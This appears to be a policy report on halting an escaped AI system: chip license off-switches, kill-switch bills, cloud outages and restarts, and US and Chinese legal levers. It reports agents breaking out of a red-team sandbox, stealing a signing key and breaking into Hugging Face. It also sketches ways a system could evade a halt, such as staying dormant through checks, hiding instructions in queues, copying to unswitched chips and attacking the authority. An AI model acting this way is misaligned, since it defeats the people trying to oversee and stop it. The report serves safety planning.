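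A stolen key would be worse in an AI emergency, because the thief could sign unlimited licenses. A company can replace a stolen signing key like the one OpenAI's agents took in July, but Petrie's main design builds the matching public key into the circuit. Nobody could change it on existing chips, so their off-switch would no longer work against the thief. He therefore recommends using different keys for different batches of chips and requiring several independent parties to cooperate on each signature. The signing requirement would also determine how many parties had to refuse before the chips stopped, which matters if the parties are governments.

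The connection between the chips and the authority could also fail. Petrie proposes licenses that last long enough for the connection to be restored, for example several days, and emergency routes such as satellite links or couriers carrying storage devices.

Some data centers are kept offline for security. Each license renewal would require them to send out roughly 10 kilobytes of nonces, equivalent to several pages of text, and Petrie expects their owners to worry about leaks. Because nonces look random, an inspector could have trouble telling them from an encrypted message. Responders who had isolated a building because of an AI system inside would have no reason to allow this traffic, since they would want the chips' licenses to run out.

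### How long a license should last

Suppose a license lasts for a period *T* at full speed and chips renew at different times, each just as its license runs out. When the authority stops signing, the chips have between zero and *T* left, so they stop after *T*/2 on average. The share that has stopped after a time *t* is

$$\frac{t}{T} \quad \text{for } t \le T$$

The same formula applies when a chip loses its connection by accident, because a broken cable affects the chip in the same way as a refusal by the authority.

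| License length | Average time to stop | Chips stopped one hour after a refusal | Chips stopped by an accidental 12-hour outage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 30 minutes | 100% | 100% |
| 1 day | 12 hours | 4% | 50% |
| 1 week | 3.5 days | 0.6% | 7% |
| 30 days | 15 days | 0.1% | 2% |

If chips ran on one-day licenses, a 12-hour licensing outage would stop half of the world's licensed chips, which no operator would accept. Chips would have to renew early to keep time in reserve. If they renew every day but always have at least two days left, an outage of less than two days stops none of them. Once renewals are refused, however, the first chip stops only after two days and the last after three. Each extra hour of guaranteed protection against outages therefore also gives the system that responders want to halt at least one more hour to run.

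Responders acted 5 hours and 34 minutes after OpenAI's July 19 alert. If an authority had started refusing daily licenses at the moment of the alert, only 23% of the chips would have stopped by then, even without a reserve.

A copy that needs several chips would be interrupted sooner, because it fails when the first chip stops. With eight chips that renew independently, the first stops after *T*/9 on average, or 2 hours and 40 minutes for a daily license. The gain is small, because an operator can renew all eight at the same time, and a system can restart on other chips that still have an allowance.

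Short licenses also put demands on the hardware. One of Petrie's alternative blocks permanently uses up one bit of memory at each renewal. He calculates that 2,000 bits would last five years with daily licenses but only 83 days with hourly ones. In the version without cryptography, each license reveals part of a stored secret, so he proposes renewing the license only once a month.

The authority could issue long licenses in normal times and shorter ones when warning signs accumulate, if the design lets it vary their length. Even so, refusing to renew a license is too slow to be the first response. It is better suited to machines that no other measure can reach, and even then the AI system would have hours or days to copy itself to chips without an off-switch.

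The authority also has to know which licenses to refuse. If responders can't identify the chips involved, the authority would have to refuse all licenses, including those for hospitals and the responders themselves. Petrie suggests that future licenses could permit only particular model weights or approved workloads. An authority could then stop one model on every licensed chip and leave other work running, which no existing method can do. A refusal is easy to reverse, because the chips work again as soon as they receive valid licenses.

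### Chips already sold

Manufacturers can't add an off-switch to the circuits of a finished chip. Petrie notes that new hardware usually takes years to design and manufacture, and that new AI chips take even longer to displace older ones.

If the total stock of AI computing power grows 2.5-fold a year, as sales have, and every new chip after some date has an off-switch, the share of computing power without one after *n* years is

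$$\frac{1}{2.5^n}$$

if owners retire no old chips. This comes to 40% after one year, 16% after two and 6% after three.

Design and production might add two or three years, so covering 94% of computing power could take five or six. The share of chips covered would rise more slowly, because newer chips are faster.

The old chips would also still exist, and their share falls only because new chips outnumber them. The 20 million H100e sold by the end of 2025 could in principle run 2.5 million copies of a trillion-parameter model, and that upper limit drops only as the chips wear out or owners scrap them.

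Two proposals could cover existing chips sooner. Petrie earlier suggested enforcing licenses through firmware, using security hardware that chips already have. He considers this the fastest route but warns that a sophisticated physical attack on a single weak point might defeat it. Scher and Thiergart describe a separate secure processor that supervises an AI chip, with an enclosure that destroys the chip if somebody tampers with it. In November 2024, they thought one version could probably be designed and tested in less than two years and then fitted to existing chips. They found that the vast majority of the mechanisms they reviewed still needed years of research.

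Either approach needs the owner's cooperation. Smugglers are unlikely to install a license check, and Chinese chip makers would adopt one only if their government wanted it.

### The dispute over kill switches

*Secure, Governable Chips*, a 2024 report from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, argued that controls on chips could manage security risks more precisely than broad export bans. Petrie's argument applies more directly to emergencies. He accepts that physical control of data centers is the most straightforward method, but expects commercial and strategic pressure to put many chips where oversight is weak. He argues that an off-switch would be especially valuable if the risks changed suddenly, for example if a leading developer found that a common training method produced power-seeking systems.

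In July 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoor risks in the H20, a chip the company had made less powerful to comply with US export rules. The regulator cited calls by US lawmakers for tracking features in exported chips, but published no evidence of a backdoor. Vietnam Star reported that Chinese officials also warned Nvidia against adding such features.

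Nvidia responded within days, as Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia opposes potential kill switch feature in exported chips* (2025) shows. In *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, the company denied that its GPUs had backdoors or kill switches and argued that they never should. It said a hardwired switch would be "a permanent flaw beyond user control" that attackers could exploit, and that GPUs are used in medical scanners and air-traffic radar as well as in AI. Nvidia cited the Clipper chip, an encryption chip that the US National Security Agency introduced in 1993 with a built-in way for the government to read messages. Researchers found serious flaws in it, and users distrusted it because the government had access.

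The Clipper comparison only partly fits Petrie's design. His blocks don't need to read anyone's data, and he has published how they work. Nvidia's point about permanence is stronger, because software updates can't repair a faulty circuit or replace a hardwired key.

Thousands of security blocks would make a chip harder to unlock, but they wouldn't protect it from somebody who wants to stop it, who could attack the keys or the connection instead. If most of the world's AI chips depended on one authority, that authority would be an attractive target for sabotage. An AI system might also disable it to deprive responders of the models they use to investigate. The objection is therefore strongest against a single worldwide scheme with short licenses.

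A location check can't disable anything, so none of this applies to it. Nvidia itself distinguished between a hardwired switch and optional software that the customer controls, and it later built such software. In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents Nvidia, called the tracking requirements then before Congress "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." But according to Newsroom America, Representative Bill Foster says Nvidia's staff told him privately, "yeah, of course we can do this." Nvidia hasn't confirmed this, though its November announcement makes Foster's account more plausible.

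Chinese regulators still have some reason to be suspicious. A location check and a license both rely on a protected key in the chip and regular contact with an outside server. Once a chip has these, its maker might be able to add a license requirement through a firmware update, and a foreign buyer would struggle to rule that out. Petrie concedes that outsiders could trust his design only after investigating in detail how the manufacturer designed and built the chip and handled its keys.

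### The Chip Security Act

The main US bill on the subject, the Chip Security Act, would require ways to detect smuggling, not an off-switch. Lawmakers introduced it in May 2025, and a House committee approved a version in March 2026. In June, Representative Bill Huizenga of Michigan submitted another version as an amendment in the House. *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026) would still give the Commerce Department a year to require a "chip security mechanism" for exported AI chips.

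The department could accept inspections, company statements, location checks or other methods, and could vary them by region or company. An exporter might therefore comply without adding any new feature to the chip.

Under the amendment's interpretation clauses, nothing in the text directs the department to require location checks that need physical changes to the hardware, or a mechanism that may hinder a chip's functioning, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". Geofencing means disabling a chip outside a permitted area. These clauses don't prohibit a company from building an off-switch. They also leave the department's other export-control powers unchanged, so they don't settle whether it could demand one under a different law.

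Some provisions would be useful in an AI emergency. The department could record each exported chip's location and current user. It could also require companies to report when they can't confirm that a chip is where it should be or find signs of tampering. Such a report might be the first indication that somebody has taken over a group of machines.

Huizenga's June amendment is weaker on verification than the committee's March bill. The bill required reliable verification "to the maximum extent practicable", as quoted by Rehman. The amendment requires it only as far as is consistent with recommendations that the department itself would write. Rehman also objects that the deadlines are longer than in the original bill, and suspects that industry pressure is the reason.

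The Chip Security Act was not yet law in early December 2026. After Senator Scott's approval on December 3, congressional leaders were expected to publish the final defense bill within days, with the act attached. IANS's *Republican Senator says US must pass chip export-control law now* (2026) reports that Senator Jim Banks was still urging the Senate to pass the bill's export controls that weekend.

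If the June deadlines survive and the bill becomes law on December 31, 2026, the department would have to report its recommendations by late July 2027, propose rules by late September and issue final rules by the end of that year. It would then have until the end of 2028 to complete its first assessment of stronger mechanisms, including ways to prevent unauthorized use, and up to two more years to require any it considers appropriate.

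## What else stops, and how services restart

Halting an AI system usually stops ordinary services as well, because AI shares buildings, networks and management software with much of the cloud. Accidental outages are the best available evidence of how much damage this would do, and they show that restarting can take far longer than the interruption itself. When a Google site in London lost power for 80 minutes in October 2026, the disruption lasted more than six hours.

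### Shared and dedicated sites

Cloud providers divide their infrastructure into regions, which usually contain several availability zones. A zone is one or more data centers with their own power and cooling. Providers often put AI chips in the same zones as ordinary servers. A bank's chatbot, for example, answers faster if the model is near the database that holds the bank's account records. Sharing a site also saves the provider from duplicating substations, fiber and security staff.

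Cutting power to a shared site stops every customer's services, whereas suspending one account leaves the others running. Responders could also switch off only the AI chips. Scher and Thiergart note that US export controls already distinguish AI chips from other chips, and they suggest using a similar distinction to decide which data centers an international agreement should cover. Technicians could tell which racks to switch off because racks of AI chips draw much more power than ordinary ones. But switching them off would also stop recommendation systems and other companies' models, and any agent harness on an ordinary server would keep running.

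Dedicated AI campuses, such as the one Amazon built for Anthropic at New Carlisle, are easier to halt selectively because cutting their power would probably affect few services unrelated to AI. Cutting power at New Carlisle could still interrupt a hospital that uses Claude, if the campus serves the model to customers as well as training it. A dedicated campus may also depend on its owner's company-wide control plane and backbone, and disrupting those systems would affect the owner's other sites.

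A narrow command can also stop too much by mistake. *The 10 Biggest Cloud Outages Of 2026* (Haranas, 2026) describes a Cloudflare cleanup job in February that was supposed to remove unused address blocks. The job treated an empty value as an instruction to remove every block, and withdrew about 1,100 of them before engineers reversed the change. Providers can limit how much capacity one automated command may remove, but an emergency halt might have to override that limit.

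### Two large outages

Northern Virginia is the oldest and largest region of Amazon Web Services (AWS), and one of four in the United States, according to Fortune (2025). At 11:48 p.m. Pacific time on October 19, 2025, two copies of a program that updates the region's domain name records interfered with each other and deleted every address for DynamoDB, a database that many customers and other AWS services depend on. The disruption lasted 14 hours and 32 minutes, according to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption*.

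Virtual machines already running were unaffected, but customers couldn't reliably start new ones. Many administrators couldn't log in for the first hour and a half, and customers couldn't open support cases for nearly three hours. Callers to companies that use Amazon's call center software heard busy tones or dead air. The outage disrupted Snapchat, the payment app Venmo and the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, among others. The analytics firm CyberCube estimated that it affected more than 2,000 large organizations and possibly 70,000 in total, according to CIR Magazine's *AWS outage*.

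A similar failure would be a bad way to stop an AI system. Instances already running in the region would keep computing, and responders might be unable to shut them down. In the AWS failure, the management software gradually lost contact with the physical servers, and it couldn't process changes to the virtual machines on a server until it regained contact. Responders who disable a control plane may therefore harm many other customers and lose their most precise way to stop the AI system, while the system keeps running.

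Parametrix, which sells insurance against cloud outages, estimated that the AWS outage cost US companies $500 million to $650 million (Insurance Edge, *Parametrix Estimates AWS Outage Costs*, 2025). It counted two critical phases totaling about ten hours, so the average loss was $50 million to $65 million an hour. CyberCube estimated insured losses worldwide at $38 million to $581 million (Carrier Management, 2025). If the alarm has a 10% chance of being right and the halt has a 50% chance of working, a halt that costs $500 million to $650 million is justified only if the AI system would otherwise do more than $10 billion to $13 billion of harm.

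Microsoft's outage of November 12, 2026 lasted 23 hours and 50 minutes, based on the times in 365Fanatic's *Microsoft 365 outage 12 November 2026*. Microsoft's *Post Incident Report* (2026) attributes the outage to a hidden Windows defect that made its gateway servers unresponsive under heavy load. As servers failed, the service automatically moved their traffic to others. Customers lost access to email, Teams, the AI assistant Copilot and the security product Defender. According to SIU News' *SIU experts* (2026), the outage reached 74 countries and disrupted banks, courts and online classes, and some people went back to telephones and meeting in person.

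Estimates of insured losses from the Microsoft outage range from $100 million to $700 million, according to Howard's *Insurance Loss Estimates for Microsoft Outage Range From $100M to $700M* (2026). The consulting firm Anderson Economic Group estimated that November's technology outages, including one that disrupted air travel, cost the US more than $6 billion in total, according to CBS News' *Epic tech fails now do more economic harm than many natural disasters* (2026). The lasting cost may be lower. Kevin Sylwester, an economist at Southern Illinois University, told SIU News that the total effect of the Microsoft outage would be small if economic activity rebounded the next day. Hospitals can't always make up for delayed treatment the way a shop can make up for a lost day of orders, and insurance estimates don't measure the resulting harm.

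Halting a large cloud to stop an AI system would also affect the people responding to the emergency. According to Haranas, the Microsoft outage hit users including police departments, OpenAI and Anthropic. Officials could lose the email and security tools they were using to coordinate the halt, so they should keep the most important phone numbers on paper.

### How an intended halt would differ

Officials can choose when an intended halt starts and exempt hospitals or emergency services. They can also warn customers in advance, although a public warning might alert the AI system. An intended halt could interrupt services for much longer than an accidental outage, which engineers fix as soon as they can, because responders have to keep the machines off until they are confident that the AI system won't come back.

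Most accidental outages affect one provider or one region, and Uptime Institute's *Cloud availability improved in 2025* (2026) notes that applications designed to run in several zones or regions can continue through an outage. If responders deliberately halted several clouds at once because they didn't know where the AI system was, even well-prepared customers would have nowhere to move their applications.

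An accidental suspension in May 2026 resembled an intended halt more than either of the two large outages did. Google's automated systems suspended the account of Railway, a company that hosts other developers' software, and Railway's customers suffered widespread downtime, according to the monitoring service IncidentHub. As with resellers, a provider should check whether a customer hosts other businesses before suspending it.

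### Services that depend on a hosted model

Withdrawing a model can stop a service even if every data center stays on. In *Preparing for an AI 'kill switch'*, McEachran (2026) warns that a forced shutdown of AI models could disrupt daily work around the world, and advises organizations to plan for one. There seems to be no public list of which hospitals, firms and government offices depend on which hosted models, so officials deciding on a halt would have to guess at much of the damage.

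The fallback varies by service. In 2024, the US health system Kaiser Permanente gave clinicians at its 40 hospitals access to Abridge, a cloud service that drafts medical notes from recordings of visits. If Abridge fails, clinicians can write the notes themselves, which takes longer but needn't stop treatment. The British government's Humphrey tools, which in 2025 relied on models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, help civil servants with tasks such as sorting responses to public consultations. Officials can postpone that work or do it by hand.

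Manual fallback is harder when a firm has reduced its staff. The payments company Klarna said in 2024 that an assistant built on OpenAI's technology was doing the work of 700 customer service agents. A company that no longer employs those people can't quickly replace the assistant if it stops. Fallback also gets harder over time, because staff who rarely do a task by hand get slower at it.

Another developer's model is a quicker substitute, provided the firm has already tested it and the other developer has spare capacity. Suppose *n* equally large suppliers each use a share *u* of their capacity. If one stops and its customers spread evenly over the others, each remaining supplier needs

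$$u \times \frac{n}{n-1}$$

of its capacity. With four suppliers at 80%, the result is 107%, so the other three would have to turn some customers away. The same problem arose in London, where work and database requests from the failed zone overloaded parts of the two remaining zones. A supplier can reserve capacity for hospitals and emergency services, but somebody has to draw up that list beforehand.

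The most independent fallback is an open-weight model run on an organization's own hardware, like the one Hugging Face used in its investigation. The organization can run a smaller model on cheaper machines and accept worse results. Even this fallback would fail if officials ordered every owner of AI chips to switch them off.

### Restarting a site after a power failure

The London outage on October 20, 2026 is a useful model for a deliberate power cut because the servers lost both grid and backup power. One of the site's two supply lines was disconnected for repairs when an underground cable on the other failed. The generators didn't start because their controllers detected voltage on the disconnected line and ignored the open breaker between that line and the servers. Neiss (2026), in *Google Cloud*, gives the times:

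| British time | What happened | Time since the previous step |
|---|---|---|
| 7:00 | The backup batteries ran out | |
| 8:20 | Power returned | 1 hour 20 minutes |
| 11:13 | Enough of the storage systems had recovered | 2 hours 53 minutes |
| 11:45 | Google began to admit requests gradually | 32 minutes |
| 13:08 | 99.5% of virtual machines were working | 1 hour 23 minutes |

Any restart begins with restoring power and cooling, usually in stages so that thousands of servers don't draw their starting current at once. The network comes next, along with the systems that translate names into addresses and check passwords, because most other software needs them. Engineers need access that doesn't depend on these systems, as Facebook's 2021 outage showed. Storage has to recover before the programs that depend on it, and customers' machines come last.

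Storage is slow to recover because an abrupt stop can interrupt a server while it is saving data. Databases keep a log of recent changes, which they use after a crash to finish or undo incomplete ones. Anything that existed only in memory is lost. An AI training run loses the work done since the weights were last saved. If a cluster of 100,000 chips saves a copy every 30 minutes, an abrupt stop loses 15 minutes of work on average, or 25,000 chip-hours. An orderly shutdown avoids much of this loss, but gives the AI system time to react.

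The control plane can then fail under the load of the restart, as AWS's did in 2025. After engineers repaired the DynamoDB addresses at 2:25 a.m., the management software tried to reconnect to all its physical servers. It had so many to reconnect that attempts expired before it could complete them, and each expired attempt added another to the queue. For example, if 60,000 servers needed to reconnect, the software could handle 100 per second and each attempt expired after five minutes, only 30,000 would succeed in time. The other half would have to try again while new requests arrived.

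AWS had no established procedure for this situation. At 4:14 a.m., its engineers limited incoming work and began restarting parts of the management software. By 5:28, the software had reconnected to every server. Another backlog then delayed network connections for new virtual machines. AWS removed its last limits on starting them at 1:50 p.m., more than 11 hours after it had fixed the original fault.

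Returning users cause a further surge. People reload pages, programs repeat failed requests, and messages that piled up during the outage arrive together. Well-designed programs wait longer after each failed attempt and add a random delay, so they don't all retry at once. Microsoft needed about 12 more hours to monitor its systems and clear delayed email before it declared its November outage resolved.

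These times assume that the equipment still works. In March 2026, drone strikes damaged AWS data centers in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain, and water from fire suppression caused further damage at some. AWS expected the return to normal operations to "take several months", according to IncidentHub. Responders who have a choice should therefore open a breaker instead of destroying the equipment it powers.

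### Keeping the halted system off

The procedures that restore ordinary services quickly would also restore an AI system. During the London outage, Google prioritized existing workloads and warned that customers might not yet be able to create new ones, according to Google Cloud's *Multiple services are experiencing issues in the europe-west2 region* (2026). A halted AI system would count as an existing workload, and Kubernetes would restart its copies automatically.

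Responders therefore have to change what will restart before they restore the power. They can suspend the accounts involved, set the number of copies to zero and remove scheduled jobs. They also have to check the queues of waiting tasks. AWS processed its backlog of messages after its outage, which is what customers normally want, but an agent could have left instructions in such a backlog. Harnesses elsewhere may still be sending requests, so the provider should block their credentials before it reopens the service.

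A cautious provider would restart a few servers first, with no outside connections, and check the running software against a list of what should be running. It could then watch the servers' power use and network traffic before restarting the next group. This is slower than an ordinary restart, and an AI system that had planned for the check could stay dormant until it was over. To limit that risk, the provider can rebuild servers from clean copies of their software, as OpenAI did with its compromised cluster, instead of restarting them from their old disks.

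Customers' data is harder to replace, because a recent backup may contain files the system left behind, and an older one lacks recent work. OpenAI stopped its agents 22 days after the first alert. If a hospital faced the same delay and restored a backup from before the alert, it would lose at least three weeks of patient records, unless staff could check the newer ones and copy them across separately.

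## Who controls the levers in the United States and China

The United States and China together have more than four fifths of the world's AI computing power, so what their governments can order matters most. Private companies hold almost every lever in the United States. In China, the state owns the networks and the electricity grid, but private companies run several of the largest clouds.

| Lever | Country | Who owns it | Who operates it | Who can direct it | Whether anyone has used it |
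|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud | US | Private hyperscalers and neoclouds | The same firms | The firms themselves, and courts | Yes, firms have suspended customers and stopped agents |
| Cloud | China | Alibaba, Tencent, ByteDance and Huawei, and the state carriers | The same firms | The firms, and regulators for public AI services | Chatbot makers switched off features during exams in 2025 |
| Network | US | Many private carriers | The same carriers | The carriers, courts, and the president in war or under threat of war | Carriers cut off McColo in 2008, but nobody has cut off the country |
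| Network | China | Three state carriers | The same carriers | The State Council (China's cabinet) and ministries | Yes, in Xinjiang for ten months from July 2009 |
| Electricity | US | About 3,000 utilities | Utilities, with regional grid operators | State and federal regulators, mainly to keep the grid stable | For shortages and unpaid bills |
| Electricity | China | Two national state companies and a provincial one | The same companies | Central and provincial governments | Yes, against cryptocurrency mines in 2021 and factories in 2022 |
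| Chips | US | Data center owners | The same owners or their tenants | The Commerce Department, for exports | No, the chips have no off-switch |
| Chips | China | Data center owners | The same owners or their tenants | The central government, through rules for chip makers | No known off-switch |

The chip rows are similar because neither government can stop chips that are already installed. Nvidia, Google and Amazon design their AI chips in the United States, but Taiwan's TSMC makes most of them. In China, Huawei designs AI chips and the partly state-owned SMIC makes them. Many Chinese data centers also use Nvidia chips. Control over chip design or manufacturing would help in an emergency only if future chips needed a license to run.

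### What the US government can order today

US officials have few legal powers designed to halt a computer system. No electricity law lets them quickly cut a data center's power for this purpose. The Communications Act of 1934 lets the president close wire communication facilities after proclaiming a war or a threat of war. Lawyers disagree about how far this power extends to the internet, and an escaped AI system built by an American company would not clearly count as a threat of war.

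Standard Operating Procedure 303 is the closest thing to a rehearsed procedure. The federal government and mobile carriers adopted it in 2006 for shutting down wireless service, for instance to stop someone from setting off a bomb by phone. A state official makes the request, and a federal coordinating center checks that it is genuine before passing it to the carriers. With a similar arrangement for data centers, an operator would not have to judge whether the caller demanding a shutdown was an official or an AI system imitating one.

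Most of what the government could do in an emergency therefore depends on companies agreeing to help. The 2026 proposals would make some of that help a legal duty.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the most detailed proposal on July 23, 2026. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would give the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) 90 days to issue rules requiring certain companies to be able to do four things:

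- stop inference
- end users' access
- suspend a particular account, user or pattern of use
- shut the system down

The sponsors' announcement, the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026), adds throttling (slowing a system down), but the bill's text only tells DHS to consider requiring it.

The duty applies to a company that offers an AI system to others, for example as a hosted service, and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. The computing used to develop the system must also have cost more than $100 million at US cloud prices. A hyperscaler that sells access to another developer's model could also qualify, which would help when only the hyperscaler controls the customer's account.

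DHS could order a company to act once it determined that a "covered incident" had occurred, after consulting the secretary of commerce and the director of national intelligence. Covered incidents include unintended conduct that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in damage. They also include a system interfering with a shutdown instruction, hiding its actions from monitoring, or gaining unauthorized access to its own weights, so DHS could act before harm on that scale occurred.

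The order would take effect before any appeal. The company would have 48 hours to ask DHS to reconsider, but would have to comply in the meantime. If DHS didn't answer within five days, the request would fail automatically. The company could also challenge the order in the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days. The text doesn't say whether that court could suspend the order while it considered the case.

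A company that defies an order could, after a hearing, face fines of up to $20 million a day. A company that just meets the revenue test earns about $1.4 million a day from its system, so one day's maximum fine would equal roughly 15 days' revenue. A company earning $50 billion a year would make $20 million in three and a half hours. The largest developers might therefore care more about a court order, which DHS could ask the attorney general to seek, than about the fine.

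### What the bill would miss

The bill would not have covered the incident that made it famous, the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. Lieu and Moran introduced the bill two days after OpenAI disclosed the break-in, but its definition of a covered incident excludes anything that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing". Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the break-in began during such a test, with a model that OpenAI had not released. The bill text on Lieu's website is date-stamped July 13, eight days before OpenAI's disclosure, which may explain why it doesn't cover the incident.

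A government lawyer could argue that the agents left the test when they left their sandbox, since the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment. But the bill doesn't define "other structured testing", and OpenAI could reply that the agents were still working on their assigned exercises. DHS couldn't settle this by rule, because the bill lets it update which companies and systems are covered but not what counts as an incident.

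Open-weight models are another gap. Lieu said in August that the bill as written would not affect them (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year*, 2026). Requiring their developers to have an off-switch would achieve little anyway.

The bill also leaves out most of those who control the levers. DHS could give orders to the company responsible for the system, but not to its landlord, transit providers or utility. Its orders would cover withdrawing access and shutting down the model, the steps on the ladder of responses that fail when a company has lost control. The mid-sized firm in Colgan and colleagues' hypothetical case would probably fall below the bill's revenue threshold.

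Companies would have 15 days to report an incident after becoming aware of it, so DHS might learn of an escape too late to order anything useful. Moran's separate AI Incident Reporting Act would require reports to the Commerce Department within seven days, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *AI models are escaping their cages. It’s time for a kill switch* (2026). Both deadlines would be better suited to investigating an incident than to responding to an emergency.

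Two smaller provisions could cause trouble during a halt. A company under an order would have to notify its users as soon as practicable, and an agent with access to a user's messages could read the notice. The company would also have to preserve the model's weights and its operating records, which investigators need, but someone would have to guard the saved weights.

The bill requires DHS to verify, through audits, inspections or operating data, that the company carried out the order, but it doesn't require anyone to test the switch beforehand. Eran Kahana, a research fellow at Stanford Law School, told Hall that companies without the right policies for deciding when to act "have no prayer in a kill switch system."

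### The Senate bill, Kean's bill and California's order

Other politicians took up the idea in September 2026, after Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark suggested mandatory kill switches. Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, tried to pass his AI Emergency Button Act by unanimous consent, a procedure that skips debate but fails if a single senator objects. The Senate blocked the request (The Express Tribune, *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks*, 2026) after Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, objected, citing the bill's risks and the need to understand AI regulation better (Bolt, *Rand Paul Blocks John Kennedy's AI ‘Kill Switch’ Bill*, 2026). Because there was no vote, the episode is little evidence of how much support the idea has in the Senate.

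A week later, Representative Tom Kean Jr., a New Jersey Republican, introduced a House bill with the same name. According to his news release, carried by Targeted News Service, the bill would require AI developers to install an emergency kill switch.

| Proposal | What it would require | Of whom | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act (Lieu and Moran) | Ability to stop, suspend and shut down, and obedience to DHS orders | Companies offering the costliest AI systems, with at least $500 million in revenue from them | In the House Homeland Security Committee |
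| AI Emergency Button Act (Kennedy) | An emergency kill switch | AI developers | Blocked in the Senate in September |
| AI Emergency Button Act (Kean) | An emergency kill switch | AI developers | Introduced in the House on September 24 |
| California Executive Order N-9-26 | Expert recommendations, including on a kill switch | State agencies now, developers of frontier models if the law changes | In force since September 18, but no duty on developers |

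Lieu wants Congress to pass his bill in the "lame duck" session, between the November election and the start of the new Congress in January. If it doesn't pass, he will have to reintroduce it, but he will be in a stronger position because House Democrats will hold the majority and have elected him to their fourth-highest post. In mid-September, senators expected none of the main AI safety bills before them to advance soon, according to *Sen. John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* (Stanciuc, 2026).

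California's executive order directs a state agency to gather experts, who had two months to recommend changes to state law. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom announces world-leading experts to deliver on his AI executive order* (2026) names four advisers, including Gillian Hadfield, who studies AI and law at Johns Hopkins University, and Alondra Nelson, a former acting head of the White House science office. The order doesn't yet require a shutoff, as CBS News' *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation* explains, and the legislature would still have to make any recommendation binding. Kuang's *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* (2026) notes that the order also revives an idea from a bill Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024.

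California's plan would fix two weaknesses in the federal bill. *Governor Newsom issues executive order to accelerate independent oversight* (Governor of California, 2026) proposes that an independent organization continually check that the switch works. The state would also add loss-of-control incidents "such as the Hugging Face attack" to those its safety law covers, so the law would cover an escape during testing.

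Congress could override some of this. As introduced, the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill on the oversight of advanced AI, would bar states from imposing new obligations on developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. Kill switches aren't on that list, but the bill might prevent California from requiring the independent checks. In November, one of the sponsors published an outline that would let states keep more protective laws, according to Broadband Breakfast, but the new bill text had not yet appeared.

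### China's carriers, grid and clouds

Three state-owned companies, China Telecom, China Unicom and China Mobile, carry nearly all of China's internet traffic. State Council rules from 1996 require international connections to go through approved gateways and prohibit anyone from setting up their own. The Communist Party appoints the heads of all three carriers and has several times moved executives from one to another, so a carrier's chief who ignored an order would risk a political career as well as a job.

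China's electricity grid is similarly concentrated. State Grid supplies most of the country, China Southern Power Grid serves five southern provinces, and a company owned by the Inner Mongolian government runs the grid in western Inner Mongolia. The region has some of China's largest data centers, so a regional government controls part of the power supply for AI.

China's cloud market looks more like the American one. In early 2025, the market research firm Canalys estimated that Alibaba had about a third of Chinese spending on cloud infrastructure, Huawei just under a fifth and Tencent a tenth. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, runs a fast-growing cloud called Volcano Engine and uses a lot of computing power itself. Huawei says its employees own it, but outsiders dispute who controls it. The three carriers also sell cloud services and are among the country's largest colocation providers, so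 some private companies' servers are in state-owned buildings.

### What Chinese law allows

China's Cybersecurity Law, in force since 2017, lets the authorities temporarily restrict network communications in a specific area to protect national security and public order and to deal with a major public security incident. The State Council must decide on or approve these restrictions. This power goes well beyond anything in US peacetime law. Amendments that took effect in January 2026 added an article on AI, which calls for better risk monitoring and safety supervision but creates no separate power to halt a system.

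The provision covers communications, so it authorizes isolation rather than shutdown. The Emergency Response Law, which China revised in 2024, is more useful for cutting power. During a public security incident, it lets the government in charge of the response control buildings, equipment and the supply of electricity, fuel and gas in a specific area. Officials could therefore cut the grid supply and stop diesel deliveries under the same law. They would first have to treat the AI system's escape as a public security incident, but a Chinese court is unlikely to stop them.

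Chinese regulators can also order a company to suspend a generative AI service under rules from 2023, if the company refuses to correct a violation or the violation is serious. These rules apply only to services offered to the public in China and exempt internal research. They would not cover a Chinese developer whose agents escaped during a test, much as Lieu's bill would not have covered OpenAI.

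In February 2025, the Chinese government revised its national emergency response plan and added AI security to the risks that officials should prepare for. The plan is general and doesn't explain how to stop a running system. In September 2025, a national standards committee published the *AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration of China. The framework discusses AI escaping human control and recommends that people be able to intervene, including through "circuit breakers" that halt a system in extreme situations. It is guidance with no penalties, so it is better evidence of what regulators may later require than of what Chinese developers have built.

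Chinese officials should at least hear about an incident sooner. Since November 2025, reporting rules have given operators of critical infrastructure at most one hour to report a serious cybersecurity incident, and most other network operators four hours. A break-in by an AI agent would probably qualify. Lieu's bill would allow 15 days. However, a short deadline doesn't help if the operator hasn't noticed the break-in or is afraid to report it.

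### The case that China could halt AI faster

China's record on network shutdowns supports the common assumption that it could stop an AI system faster than the United States because its government can simply give the order. After deadly riots in Urumqi on July 5, 2009, the authorities cut off the internet in Xinjiang, a region of more than 20 million people, and didn't fully restore it until May 2010. This shows that the state can keep a large area isolated for months. However, residents could still reach some local websites, so an AI system there could have continued to communicate inside the region.

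A more recent event suggests that the international gateways can act quickly. On August 20, 2025, equipment at China's border broke connections on port 443, which most encrypted web traffic uses, for 74 minutes, according to GFW Report, a group that monitors Chinese internet censorship. Outsiders don't know whether this was a test, a mistake or a deliberate block. It didn't affect every port, so a system could have kept sending data through an unaffected one.

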